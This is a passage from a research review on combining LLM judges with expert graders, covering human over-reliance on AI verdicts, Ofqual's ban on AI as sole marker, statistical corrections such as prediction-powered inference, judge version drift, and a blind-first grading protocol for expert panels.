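Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution when a good one is available, and it should remove most of the family advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured. In a ranking that includes models from every major company, an evaluator could, for each comparison, choose judges related to neither model, or use a panel with equal numbers from each family. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced one.

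Choosing a judge from a different model family does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left a panel equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel provided.

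Reference answers work much better when a question has a definite answer. With an expert's reference, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, was a far better judge of the questions it couldn't answer than GPT-4o was without one. But the reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues found that the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Experts don't have to write every reference, since answers that GPT-4o wrote and experts verified gave 0.61. Skipping that check is risky, because when the team reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark, 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

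A reference answer also can't make up for a judge's failure to interpret it. Omni-Judge failed to recognize equivalent expressions even though it was given the correct answer. A capable judge can instead follow a flawed reference too closely. In one of Ballon and colleagues' examples, the reference listed only some of an equation's solutions. GPT-5 gave all of them, but GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct.

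A proof problem may have many valid arguments, and the hard part of grading is usually finding the gap. The judges in the proof study had an expert-refined rubric for each problem, and the best judge still passed 38% of the flawed proofs. Stricter instructions didn't help GPT-5.2 Pro much either. When Gonzalez and colleagues told it to penalize advanced theorems used without proof, its correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't graded by that stricter rule, so there was no particular reason to expect a higher correlation, but all the models' average scores also fell only slightly.

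Mixed panels help if the evaluator chooses each judge for what it adds to the others. Zhu and colleagues start with a sample of items that people have labeled. They add a judge only if combining its verdicts with those they already have improves predictions on labeled items set aside for testing. Some judges join the panel for every item, and others only for the kind of item where they help. On LLMBar, which includes wrong answers designed to look better than right ones, this method was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 judges per item. The best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and all seven judges together were right 66.9% of the time. On ordinary chatbot comparisons, the method selected only one judge.

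Without that kind of selection, larger panels have done poorly. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was clearly more accurate than its best member. For a tiebreaker, the labeled sample should consist of items that the experts disagreed on, with enough flawed work from each graded model to show whether the judge passes one model's flawed work more often than another's.

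## Do experts still decide once they have seen the model's verdict?

An expert who reviews a model judge's verdicts can catch the mistakes the judge shares with the graded model, but only if the expert is willing to disagree with the judge. The person who signs a grade has formal authority over it, but effective authority belongs to whoever's judgment determines the grade. If a senior expert signs 1,000 grades and every one matches the judge's verdict, the signed grades alone don't show whether the expert checked each item and agreed or handed nearly all the effective authority to the judge.

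### How authority shifts without anyone deciding it should

The model's verdict most directly replaces an expert's judgment when the expert follows it but would have given a different grade without seeing it. This is over-reliance if the expert's own grade would have been better.

If experts see only the items that the model flags or grades with low confidence, the model's verdict is final on all the others, unless a person has already graded them. In No More Marking's school assessments, for example, teachers usually judge only about 10% of the pairs.

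The model's interpretation of the rubric can also become the standard. Suppose a model judge fails every proof that cites a classical theorem without proving it, and the experts accept those grades because they are defensible. If the evaluator then trains new graders on those grades, the new graders will learn a stricter standard that nobody chose.

An evaluator who is happy with a model's grades may also use it to replace one of three experts, and later use a second model to replace another. The remaining expert may still sign the grade, but the two models can outvote that expert. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The teaching experts had limited time and grew tired of repetitive tasks, and the team ended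 up combining their reviews with the developers' judgment and a model judge's scores. Experts who grade less may also lose some of their skill. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, lists this among the risks of reducing human marking.

### How strongly suggestions move people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much seeing a model's suggestions influences people's labels. They asked crowd workers to label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them.

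The groups working alone chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. With the suggestions on screen, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on the presentation. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster.

GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels were used as the reference standard, although its own labels hadn't changed. The conclusions about the community would also have changed. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccine decisions when quotes were labeled without suggestions, with 4 quotes, but it had 19 when they were labeled with GPT-4's suggestions.

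Labeling themes is subjective, and these workers agreed with one another only moderately at best, so the suggestions could influence many of their labels. The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, but an evaluator could easily mistake the effect for an improvement, because people who see the same suggestion agree more with each other. Suppose two graders each independently match the model on 65% of pass-or-fail items. They will agree with each other on 54.5% of items. If seeing the model's verdict raises each grader's match rate to 90%, they will agree on 82%, even if neither understands the rubric any better.

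AI scores can sway professional graders too. Researchers gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was randomly labeled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague, according to PsyPost. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, according to Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026). Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger with the AI label. That is a relative increase, so a gap of 10 points would become about 12. The comparison measures only the extra deference teachers gave to AI. Some teachers may also have followed a colleague's wrong score, so measuring the full effect of seeing a score would require a group that saw none.

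In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw wrong AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than a group that saw none. Adding written reasoning increased this over-reliance further, but highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a model's output help a reviewer. Crowd workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's own model. The reference standard came from higher-quality human ratings.

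An AI fact-checker did the same task. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority view of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those 280 and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The real gain may be slightly smaller, because the team chose the threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the gain.

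Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They compared nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output with a group that worked without help. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
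|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
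| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that clearly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Since overall accuracy changed little, raters who saw all three were probably right on only about 40% to 50% of the sentences the AI got wrong, which is worse than they would have done with no help.

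The likely reason is that raters who see only evidence still have to decide for themselves, while raters who see a verdict with an argument for it can treat the decision as already made. Showing opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help, possibly because the display was so long that raters ignored it. The AI also wasn't trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

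In a follow-up, several people rated each sentence with the evidence display. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Without help in a later round, individual raters reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3%. By then the evidence display made no clear difference on the hard sentences, and the fullest display made raters less accurate than they were alone. An evaluator who tests a display on new graders therefore needs to test it again once they have experience.

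At its best, the combined system still made about 167 errors. About 125 of these were in the 1,638 sentences that the AI decided alone, so reviewers could not have corrected them, whatever the screen showed. Even if reviewers had rated the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

### A list of possible errors without a verdict

Some evaluators give experts the model's objections without its verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues did this for the Open Proof Corpus. After the human judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team began giving them summaries by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, that pointed out possible gaps and missing steps. The team instructed the model not to give a final verdict. The judges said the summaries made them much more efficient and better at finding errors.

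To check for bias, the team also had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often it agreed with the human judges before and after the summaries were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had caused no bias. As a precaution, they left the summaries out of experiments in which a model judge chose the best of several proofs.

The result makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Suppose the judges graded 400 proofs before the change and about 4,600 after it, and agreed with o4-mini on 85% of them. The margin of error on the difference would be almost four percentage points. During the project, the team also adjusted the mix of problems according to how well models were doing and replaced one of the models writing the proofs. Harder proofs could have lowered agreement while the summaries raised it.

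Unchanged agreement is also slightly puzzling if the summaries worked as the judges said, because a judge who is shown a real error they would have missed should move toward o4-mini's grade for a good reason. Agreement alone can't show whether the summaries biased the judges. O4-mini also wrote more of the proofs than any other model, so its summaries may have left out errors in its own proofs, and a judge who relied on them might have stopped looking for others. Showing the summary for a random half of the proofs, and having a separate expert check a sample from each half, would have tested this more directly.

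### Measuring the effect of the display

An evaluator can measure how much the model's verdict influences senior experts by randomly splitting items into two groups. The experts grade the first group without seeing the verdict and the second after seeing it. If they agree with the model on 65% of items in the first group and 90% in the second, the estimated effect of seeing the verdict is 25 percentage points. With 400 items in each group, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points.

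The 25-point rise in agreement may understate the model's influence, because the experts would have agreed with the model on 65% of items anyway. Seeing its verdict cut their disagreements from 35% of items to 10%, a net reduction of 71%.

The evaluator also has to find out whether the changes improved the grades. On a pass-or-fail scale, every switch to the model's verdict either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose experts switch 25 of 100 grades. Accuracy rises by 11 percentage points (18 − 7) if the model is right on 18 of those, but falls by 5 if it is right on only 10. To measure this, the evaluator needs a reference standard from experts who haven't seen the model's verdict, and can use the same blind grades to correct the model's scores statistically.

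Experiments need a separate condition for the model's explanations to distinguish their effect from that of the grade alone. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial, does this by randomly showing teachers no AI input, a suggested grade, or the same grade with a short rationale and some context.

Another approach is to have experts record a grade, then show them the model's verdict and let them revise. This shows exactly which grades changed, but it may understate the model's influence in a workflow where experts see the verdict from the start. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it.

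### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of a model judge's verdicts that the reviewing expert changes. It is easy to collect because grading software can record every change. A low rate can mean that the model is accurate or that the expert accepts its verdicts without checking them.

Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the expert corrects, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that the expert wrongly changes. The override rate is

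*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Very different values can give the same rate, as in these two invented cases with pass-or-fail grades.

| | Accurate judge, careful expert | Weak judge, passive expert |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts that are wrong | 5% | 25% |
| Errors the expert corrects | 80% | 20% |
| Correct verdicts the expert changes | 1% | 0% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Final grades that are wrong | 2% | 20% |

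A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. The model may have improved, or the experts may be tired or no longer expect to find mistakes.

In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the physician who read the model's critiques never overrode the model, but physicians working blind rejected about a quarter of its answers on other items.

An evaluator can estimate *c* directly by planting verdicts known to be wrong, as in the experiment with Greek teachers, and counting how many the experts correct. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones, because an expert who notices an absurd grade may still accept a subtle misreading of the rubric.

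### When experts should defer

An expert may be right to change a grade after seeing the model's verdict. In Jain and colleagues' first round, a typical rater would have been more accurate by copying the AI on every sentence. Raters relied on the AI too little, and even with the most persuasive display, they were wrong on 14% of the hard sentences that it had got right.

Whether to defer depends on who is more likely to be right when the two disagree. If the model is right on a share *a* of pass-or-fail items, the expert on a share *p*, and their errors are independent, the model is right in this share of their disagreements:

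*a*(1 − *p*) / (*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)).

With the fact-checking figures, that is about 70% for an individual rater on the full set and about 38% on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the majority of raters did better than the AI. Deferring to the model therefore makes sense on most items but not on others, and an expert who sees only its verdict can't tell which kind of item this is. But the expert has also read the work, and a specific reason to think the model is wrong should count for more than its average accuracy.

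This reasoning works best for questions whose answers don't depend on the graders. A sentence about history is true or false whoever checks it. But when physicians decide how much risk a patient should run before going to hospital, or mathematicians decide how large a gap a publishable proof can have, their judgment partly defines what good work is. Jain and colleagues similarly say that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A model may predict a profession's current standard very well, and experts who defer to it will apply that standard consistently, but they will have fewer occasions to notice that the standard is wrong or out of date.

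Experts are also accountable for the result. A student who fails an exam can reasonably expect someone to explain why, and "the model gave it a 4 and I saw no reason to change it" is a poor explanation even when 4 is the right mark.

### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

England's exam regulator, Ofqual (2024), says it told exam boards and other awarding organizations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. One reason it gives is that marking decisions require human judgment. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the regulations' definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual also cited the risk of bias and inaccuracy, and the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached a mark.

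The rule still stands. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) calls AI promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Students can also have a mark reviewed, and a fair review is harder if nobody can reliably explain the original mark. Ofqual updated its policy paper on July 16, 2026, and its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

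The ban on AI as sole marker settles who has formal authority, but it is harder to regulate who decides in practice. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from the awarding organization NCFE, makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and requires them to review and critically evaluate what the AI produces. That gives them a good reason to look carefully, but the Greek teachers were also reviewing scores they were free to change. Williamson says a key question for regulators is what type and degree of human involvement would be enough for accountability. A thorough human review of every script would also take up much of the time AI marking is supposed to save.

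Some in the industry want to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a membership body that promotes technology in assessment, points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and responses the AI marked with low confidence went to people. The fact-checking experiments suggest that dividing the work this way can be accurate. But if no person read the other responses before their marks became final, the AI would be their sole marker, even if a person signed off the exam as a whole.

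## How can experts stay the standard while a model does part of the grading?

A model judge can grade most of a benchmark while experts remain the standard, if the experts also grade a random sample of the items and the evaluator uses their grades to correct the judge's average. This corrects overall results, such as the share of answers that pass, but not individual grades, so a person still needs to decide a student's grade or judge a disputed proof.

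### Correcting the judge's average

The evaluator takes the judge's average on all items and adds the average difference between the experts' grades and the judge's grades on the sample. Suppose a judge passes 72% of 2,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 of them and pass 66%, while the judge passes 74% of the same 200. The judge is 8 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is

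72% + (66% − 74%) = 64%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Because the sample is random, the judge's bias on the sample is a fair estimate of its bias on the whole test, even if the evaluator doesn't know what causes the bias.

The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree, which the pass rates alone don't show. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive a variance that works out as

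*p*(1 − *p*) / *N* + (*d* − *b*²) / *n*,

where *p* is the judge's pass rate on *N* items, *d* is the share of the *n* sampled items on which the judge and the experts disagree, and *b* is the average difference between them. Suppose they disagree on 32 of the 200 answers: the judge passed 24 that the experts failed, and failed 8 that the experts passed. Then *d* is 16%, *b* is 8%, and the 95% margin is about 5.8 points. (The formula assumes two separate sets of items. Here the 200 belong to the 2,000, which makes the true margin slightly smaller.) Using only the 200 expert grades, the evaluator would have reported 66% with a margin of 6.6 points.

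The judge therefore helped a little, but it can also hurt. If it had disagreed with the experts on 30% of the sample, with the same 8-point bias, the margin would have been 7.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. In this example, the judge has to agree with the experts on at least 79% of items to be useful. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians less often than that on HealthBench.

A better version of the correction gives a weak judge less weight. In the same sample, experts passed 124 of the 148 answers that the judge passed (83.8%) and 8 of the 52 that it failed (15.4%). Applying those two rates to the judge's verdicts on all 2,000 answers gives

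0.72 × 83.8% + 0.28 × 15.4% = 64.6%,

with a margin of about 5.2 points. If the judge's verdicts carried no information, the two rates would be equal and the result would simply be the experts' own average. With a reasonably large sample, this version is therefore never much worse than using the experts alone.

The correction also makes some tiebreaking unnecessary. If two experts disagree on whether a sampled answer passes, the evaluator can count it as half a pass, and the corrected score then estimates the average expert's pass rate. But the correction moves the score toward the experts' mistakes as well as their standards, for example when every expert misses a faulty citation.

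### Why high agreement doesn't replace the correction

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with experts, then analyze its raw grades as if experts had given them. But a judge that agrees with experts on 95% of items can still score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, so it could rank them in the wrong order even if they are really almost 10 points apart.

Using simulations, Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical grades, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because when a judge's scores have little random noise, even a small bias toward one system looks statistically significant. Arawjo's software applies a correction and does not report any statistics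 with fewer than 15 expert labels.

### Why the sample can't contain only disputed items

The grades that senior experts gave to disputed items can give a misleading estimate of the main judge's overall error, because the judge may be less accurate on those items. Suppose several model judges disagree about 400 of the 2,000 answers. The main judge's score is 28 points too high on those and 3 points too high on the other 1,600, which averages to the same 8 points as before. If experts grade only the disputed answers, the evaluator will subtract 28 points instead of the overall 8 and report 44% instead of 64%.

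Experts can still grade more of the disputed answers, as long as the others also have a known chance of selection. Suppose they grade 100 of the 400 disputed answers and 100 of the remaining 1,600. Each disputed answer in the sample stands for 4 answers, and each undisputed one stands for 16. The weighted average bias is

(100 × 4 × 28 + 100 × 16 × 3) / 2,000 = 8 points,

which gives 64% again. Without the weights, the evaluator would subtract 15.5 points and report 56.5%. If no undisputed answer could enter the sample, no weighting could repair it.

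Having experts grade more of the items that are hard for the judge saves little work when the goal is an accurate average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) compared this approach with simple random sampling. The approach reduced the expert ratings needed by at most 12.9% when the judge predicted experts very well on one group of items and very poorly on another, and by about 2% when the contrast was moderate. Finding and fixing wrong grades is a better reason to concentrate on disputed items.

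### How many expert grades a study needs

Kim's paper, from May 2026, treats the choice of sample sizes as a two-stage design. The judge rates all *N* items, and experts then rate a random *n* of them. Let *R*² be the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts', where 0 means that the judge is no help and 1 means that it predicts the experts perfectly. The combined result is as precise as *n*\* expert ratings with no judge, where

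1 / *n*\* = (1 / *N*) × [1 + (*N* / *n* − 1)(1 − *R*²)].

Suppose the evaluator wants the precision of 200 expert ratings. If *R*² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 expert ratings are enough. Adding more judge ratings soon stops helping, because the number of expert ratings cannot fall below *n*(1 − *R*²), which here is 200 × 0.3 = 60.

An *R*² of 0.7 is optimistic for difficult work. With a pass rate of 66%, an unbiased judge must agree with the experts on about 93% of items to reach 0.7. When a judge and experts pass similar shares of the items, *R*² is roughly the square of kappa, so the best judges in PRBench, with a kappa of 0.60, would have an *R*² of about 0.36. In the example with 2,000 answers, *R*² is 0.40, the lowest value at which Arawjo considers a judge worth using. At that value, the evaluator would need 125 expert ratings instead of 65.

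The evaluator has to estimate *R*² in a pilot study before choosing the sample size. If the pilot uses easier items than the real test, the estimate will be too high and the study will have too few expert ratings. The evaluator will see the problem in the final margin of error, but by then the experts may no longer be available.

### When a corrected judge beats experts alone

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, ask when a corrected judge gives a more precise score than the same expert grades used alone. They use an older correction from epidemiology. Let *q*₁ be the share of good answers that the judge passes and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The corrected pass rate is

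(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Their result implies that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least about 85% of the time to beat experts alone, even in the best case, when half the answers are good. A judge with 90% accuracy beats them only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test for a judge.

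The choice of correction partly explains this disappointing result. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the older method is less precise than prediction-powered inference, and the difference is large in the example with 2,000 answers.

| Method | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 72% | 2.0 points |
| 200 expert grades alone | 66% | 6.6 points |
| Judge plus average difference | 64% | 5.8 points |
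| Judge's verdicts converted at the experts' pass rates | 64.6% | 5.2 points |
| Correction used by Lee and colleagues | 62.6% | about 9 points |

The judge alone has the smallest margin because the calculation ignores its bias.

Lee and colleagues chose the older method because it still works when the share of good answers differs between the expert sample and the test. For example, an evaluator might have old graded answers that are mostly bad. The method only requires that the judge's error rate on good answers be the same in both sets, and likewise its error rate on bad answers.

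That assumption can easily fail when the answers come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Gemma than for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference with a separate labeled sample for each model put Gemma ahead, although by about 15 points instead of 5.

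Experts should therefore grade a new sample for every model in a comparison. This is expensive and may be impossible for an established benchmark. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-graded benchmark of executive decisions, acknowledges that adding newer models gets harder as the organization loses access to the original experts.

### Why a judge can at best halve the expert work

A new model is often at least as good at a task as the judge that grades it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that in this situation no method of correcting the judge's grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge will need at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge grades.

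A strong model fails rarely, and a judge that makes as many errors as the model can't reliably pick out those failures. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 100 answers wrongly. At best, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half of its "fail" verdicts are mistakes. *R*² is then 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 180 expert labels alone. If the judge's errors are split evenly between right and wrong answers, that figure drops to about 125. If the judge passes all 100 wrong answers, it passes everything and adds no information.

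More generally, 100 expert labels can be worth at most 100 / (1 − *R*²) labels when combined with a judge's grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that *R*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with experts on at least half the answers but its agreement rate is no higher than the accuracy of the model being graded. In that case, 100 labels are worth at most 200. If the judge makes only half as many errors as the graded model, the limit rises to 400.

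The proof assumes that grades are pass or fail, that the expert labels are correct, and that experts label a random sample. It also assumes that the correction is right on average for any judge and uses no extra knowledge of which questions the judge is likely to grade wrongly. Dorner and colleagues also extend the result to judges that return probabilities, for prediction-powered inference in particular.

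In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the savings from judges that returned only a verdict stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's savings also stayed below a factor of two on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. These judges are old, but the limit depends on how good the judge is compared with the graded model, so it doesn't disappear when both improve.

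An evaluator can exceed the limit on savings by making judging easier than answering. Giving the judge an expert's reference answer does this for many factual questions, but less reliably for proofs. Dividing the items into groups and sampling each separately helped less, and for frontier models it rarely raised the savings above a factor of two.

The same limit applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they grade. Replacing these workers with a model judge is safer than replacing experts. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend using models to replace or assist nonexpert graders, and encourage benchmark developers to check the models against domain experts first.

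Some methods try to avoid expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels, but it has to assume that their errors are independent once the true label and other recorded information are known. This assumption is risky for model judges because they often make the same mistakes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) finds that expert sampling could gradually drop to zero with a perfect judge, but remains important with a very accurate but imperfect one.

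### When the judge changes

A correction also goes out of date when the judge changes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 189 points below. Correlation with the human scores, the usual check, would have missed this 219-point difference, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models.

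The human scores are a rough standard because they came from essay-correction websites, with only one set per essay. But the gap between the judges doesn't depend on that standard. On a separate set of English essays, the judges' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

Updating a model could change its severity almost as much as switching to a different one.

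| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if both groups wrote equally well. The provider's software may have contributed to some of these changes, since Sunkavalli ran every model through one hosting service, but the effect on a school or a benchmark is the same.

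Evaluators can detect such changes with anchor essays, a fixed set that every version of the judge scores. Sunkavalli estimated that comparing two versions' scores on the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and that detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, would take about 100 essays. This check needs no new human grades, but evaluators should store the old version's scores in case that version becomes unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did during the study.

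Correcting the new version requires human scores for the anchors. Subtracting each judge's average bias, estimated from 100 anchors, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. This removed most of the shift between versions but left many individual essays with the wrong score. Judged by the human scores and a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the students would still have received the wrong result. Averaging repeated runs of the same judge made its scores more stable but didn't correct their bias.

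### A protocol for a panel

This protocol combines these checks with the earlier evidence on flags, ties and over-reliance. Suppose a panel has to grade 600 answers from one AI system as pass or fail. Two experts can grade every answer, and a senior expert can review 150.

1. The evaluator fixes the judge's version, prompt and rule for raising flags before grading starts, and has the judge grade the anchor items. This guards against unnoticed version changes and against adjusting the rule to get a preferred result. A judge from a different family than the graded system is preferable if it is accurate enough.
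2. Both experts grade every answer and record their reasons before anyone sees the judge's verdict. The grading software then locks those grades. This prevents over-reliance in the first round and preserves expert grades that the model hasn't influenced.
3. The judge grades the same answers without seeing the experts' grades. The evaluator stores its verdicts separately, with the specific error behind each "fail". No verdict changes a grade automatically, so the judge's bias can't settle disputes unnoticed.
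4. The senior expert reviews every split item, every answer on which the experts agree but the judge differs, and a random tenth of the rest. The items arrive in mixed order with no sign of why the evaluator chose them. The random tenth is the only way to find errors that the experts and the judge share.
5. The senior expert makes a ruling, then sees the judge's stated error and may revise the ruling with a written reason. This lets the expert use a good objection while recording how much it changed.
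6. The evaluator publishes the results with and without the model's contribution.

Suppose both experts pass 330 answers, both fail 210, and they split on 60. The judge disputes 40 of the 540 agreed grades, leaving 500 undisputed. The senior expert reviews the 60 split answers, the 40 disputed ones, and 50 of the undisputed ones, for a total of 150. The evaluator could then report these scores.

| How the evaluator calculates the score | Passes out of 600 | Pass rate |
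|---|---|---|
| Experts' blind grades, counting each split as half a pass | 330 + 30 | 60.0% |
| The same, but the judge decides the splits and passes 42 | 330 + 42 | 62.0% |
| The senior expert decides the splits and passes 27 | 330 + 27 | 59.5% |
| The senior expert also changes 10 flagged passes to fails | 357 − 10 | 57.8% |
| The evaluator also allows for one wrong pass in the random tenth | 347 − 10 | 56.2% |

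Using the judge as a tiebreaker would have added 2.5 points compared with the senior expert's rulings, and its flags removed 1.7 points. The last row is much less certain because it extrapolates from one wrong grade in a sample of 50 to ten among 500. Even if the senior expert had found no errors in those 50, up to about 6% of the undisputed grades, or 30 answers, could still have been wrong. A panel that needs a tighter limit has to review more of the undisputed grades.

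Of these steps, the statistical correction has the most direct support. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two versions on four sets of texts and found that, on average, both came closer to the reference result than a small number of expert labels alone. Sunkavalli tested the anchor check, but on essays and by resampling existing scores.

The evidence for grading blind first is less direct. It comes mainly from experiments that showed crowd workers a model's suggestions but didn't compare complete expert panels with and without this step. The clinical exam showed that reviewing undisputed scores can reveal missed errors, but it didn't measure whether the final grades improved enough to justify the extra work. The same evidence makes it reasonable to hide the reason for each senior review and to show the judge's objection only after a first ruling,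 but neither has been tested directly with senior experts, and none of these studies ran the whole protocol.

Along with the scores, the evaluator should publish the judge's version and prompt, how many items the experts disagreed on, how many flags the senior expert upheld, and how many undisputed grades were wrong. For comparisons between systems, Fiedler's reporting checklist adds the judge's error rates on good and bad answers for each system, with confidence intervals, and whether the systems shared an expert sample. If those error rates differ clearly between two systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim about which is better instead of searching for the correction that gives the most favorable result.
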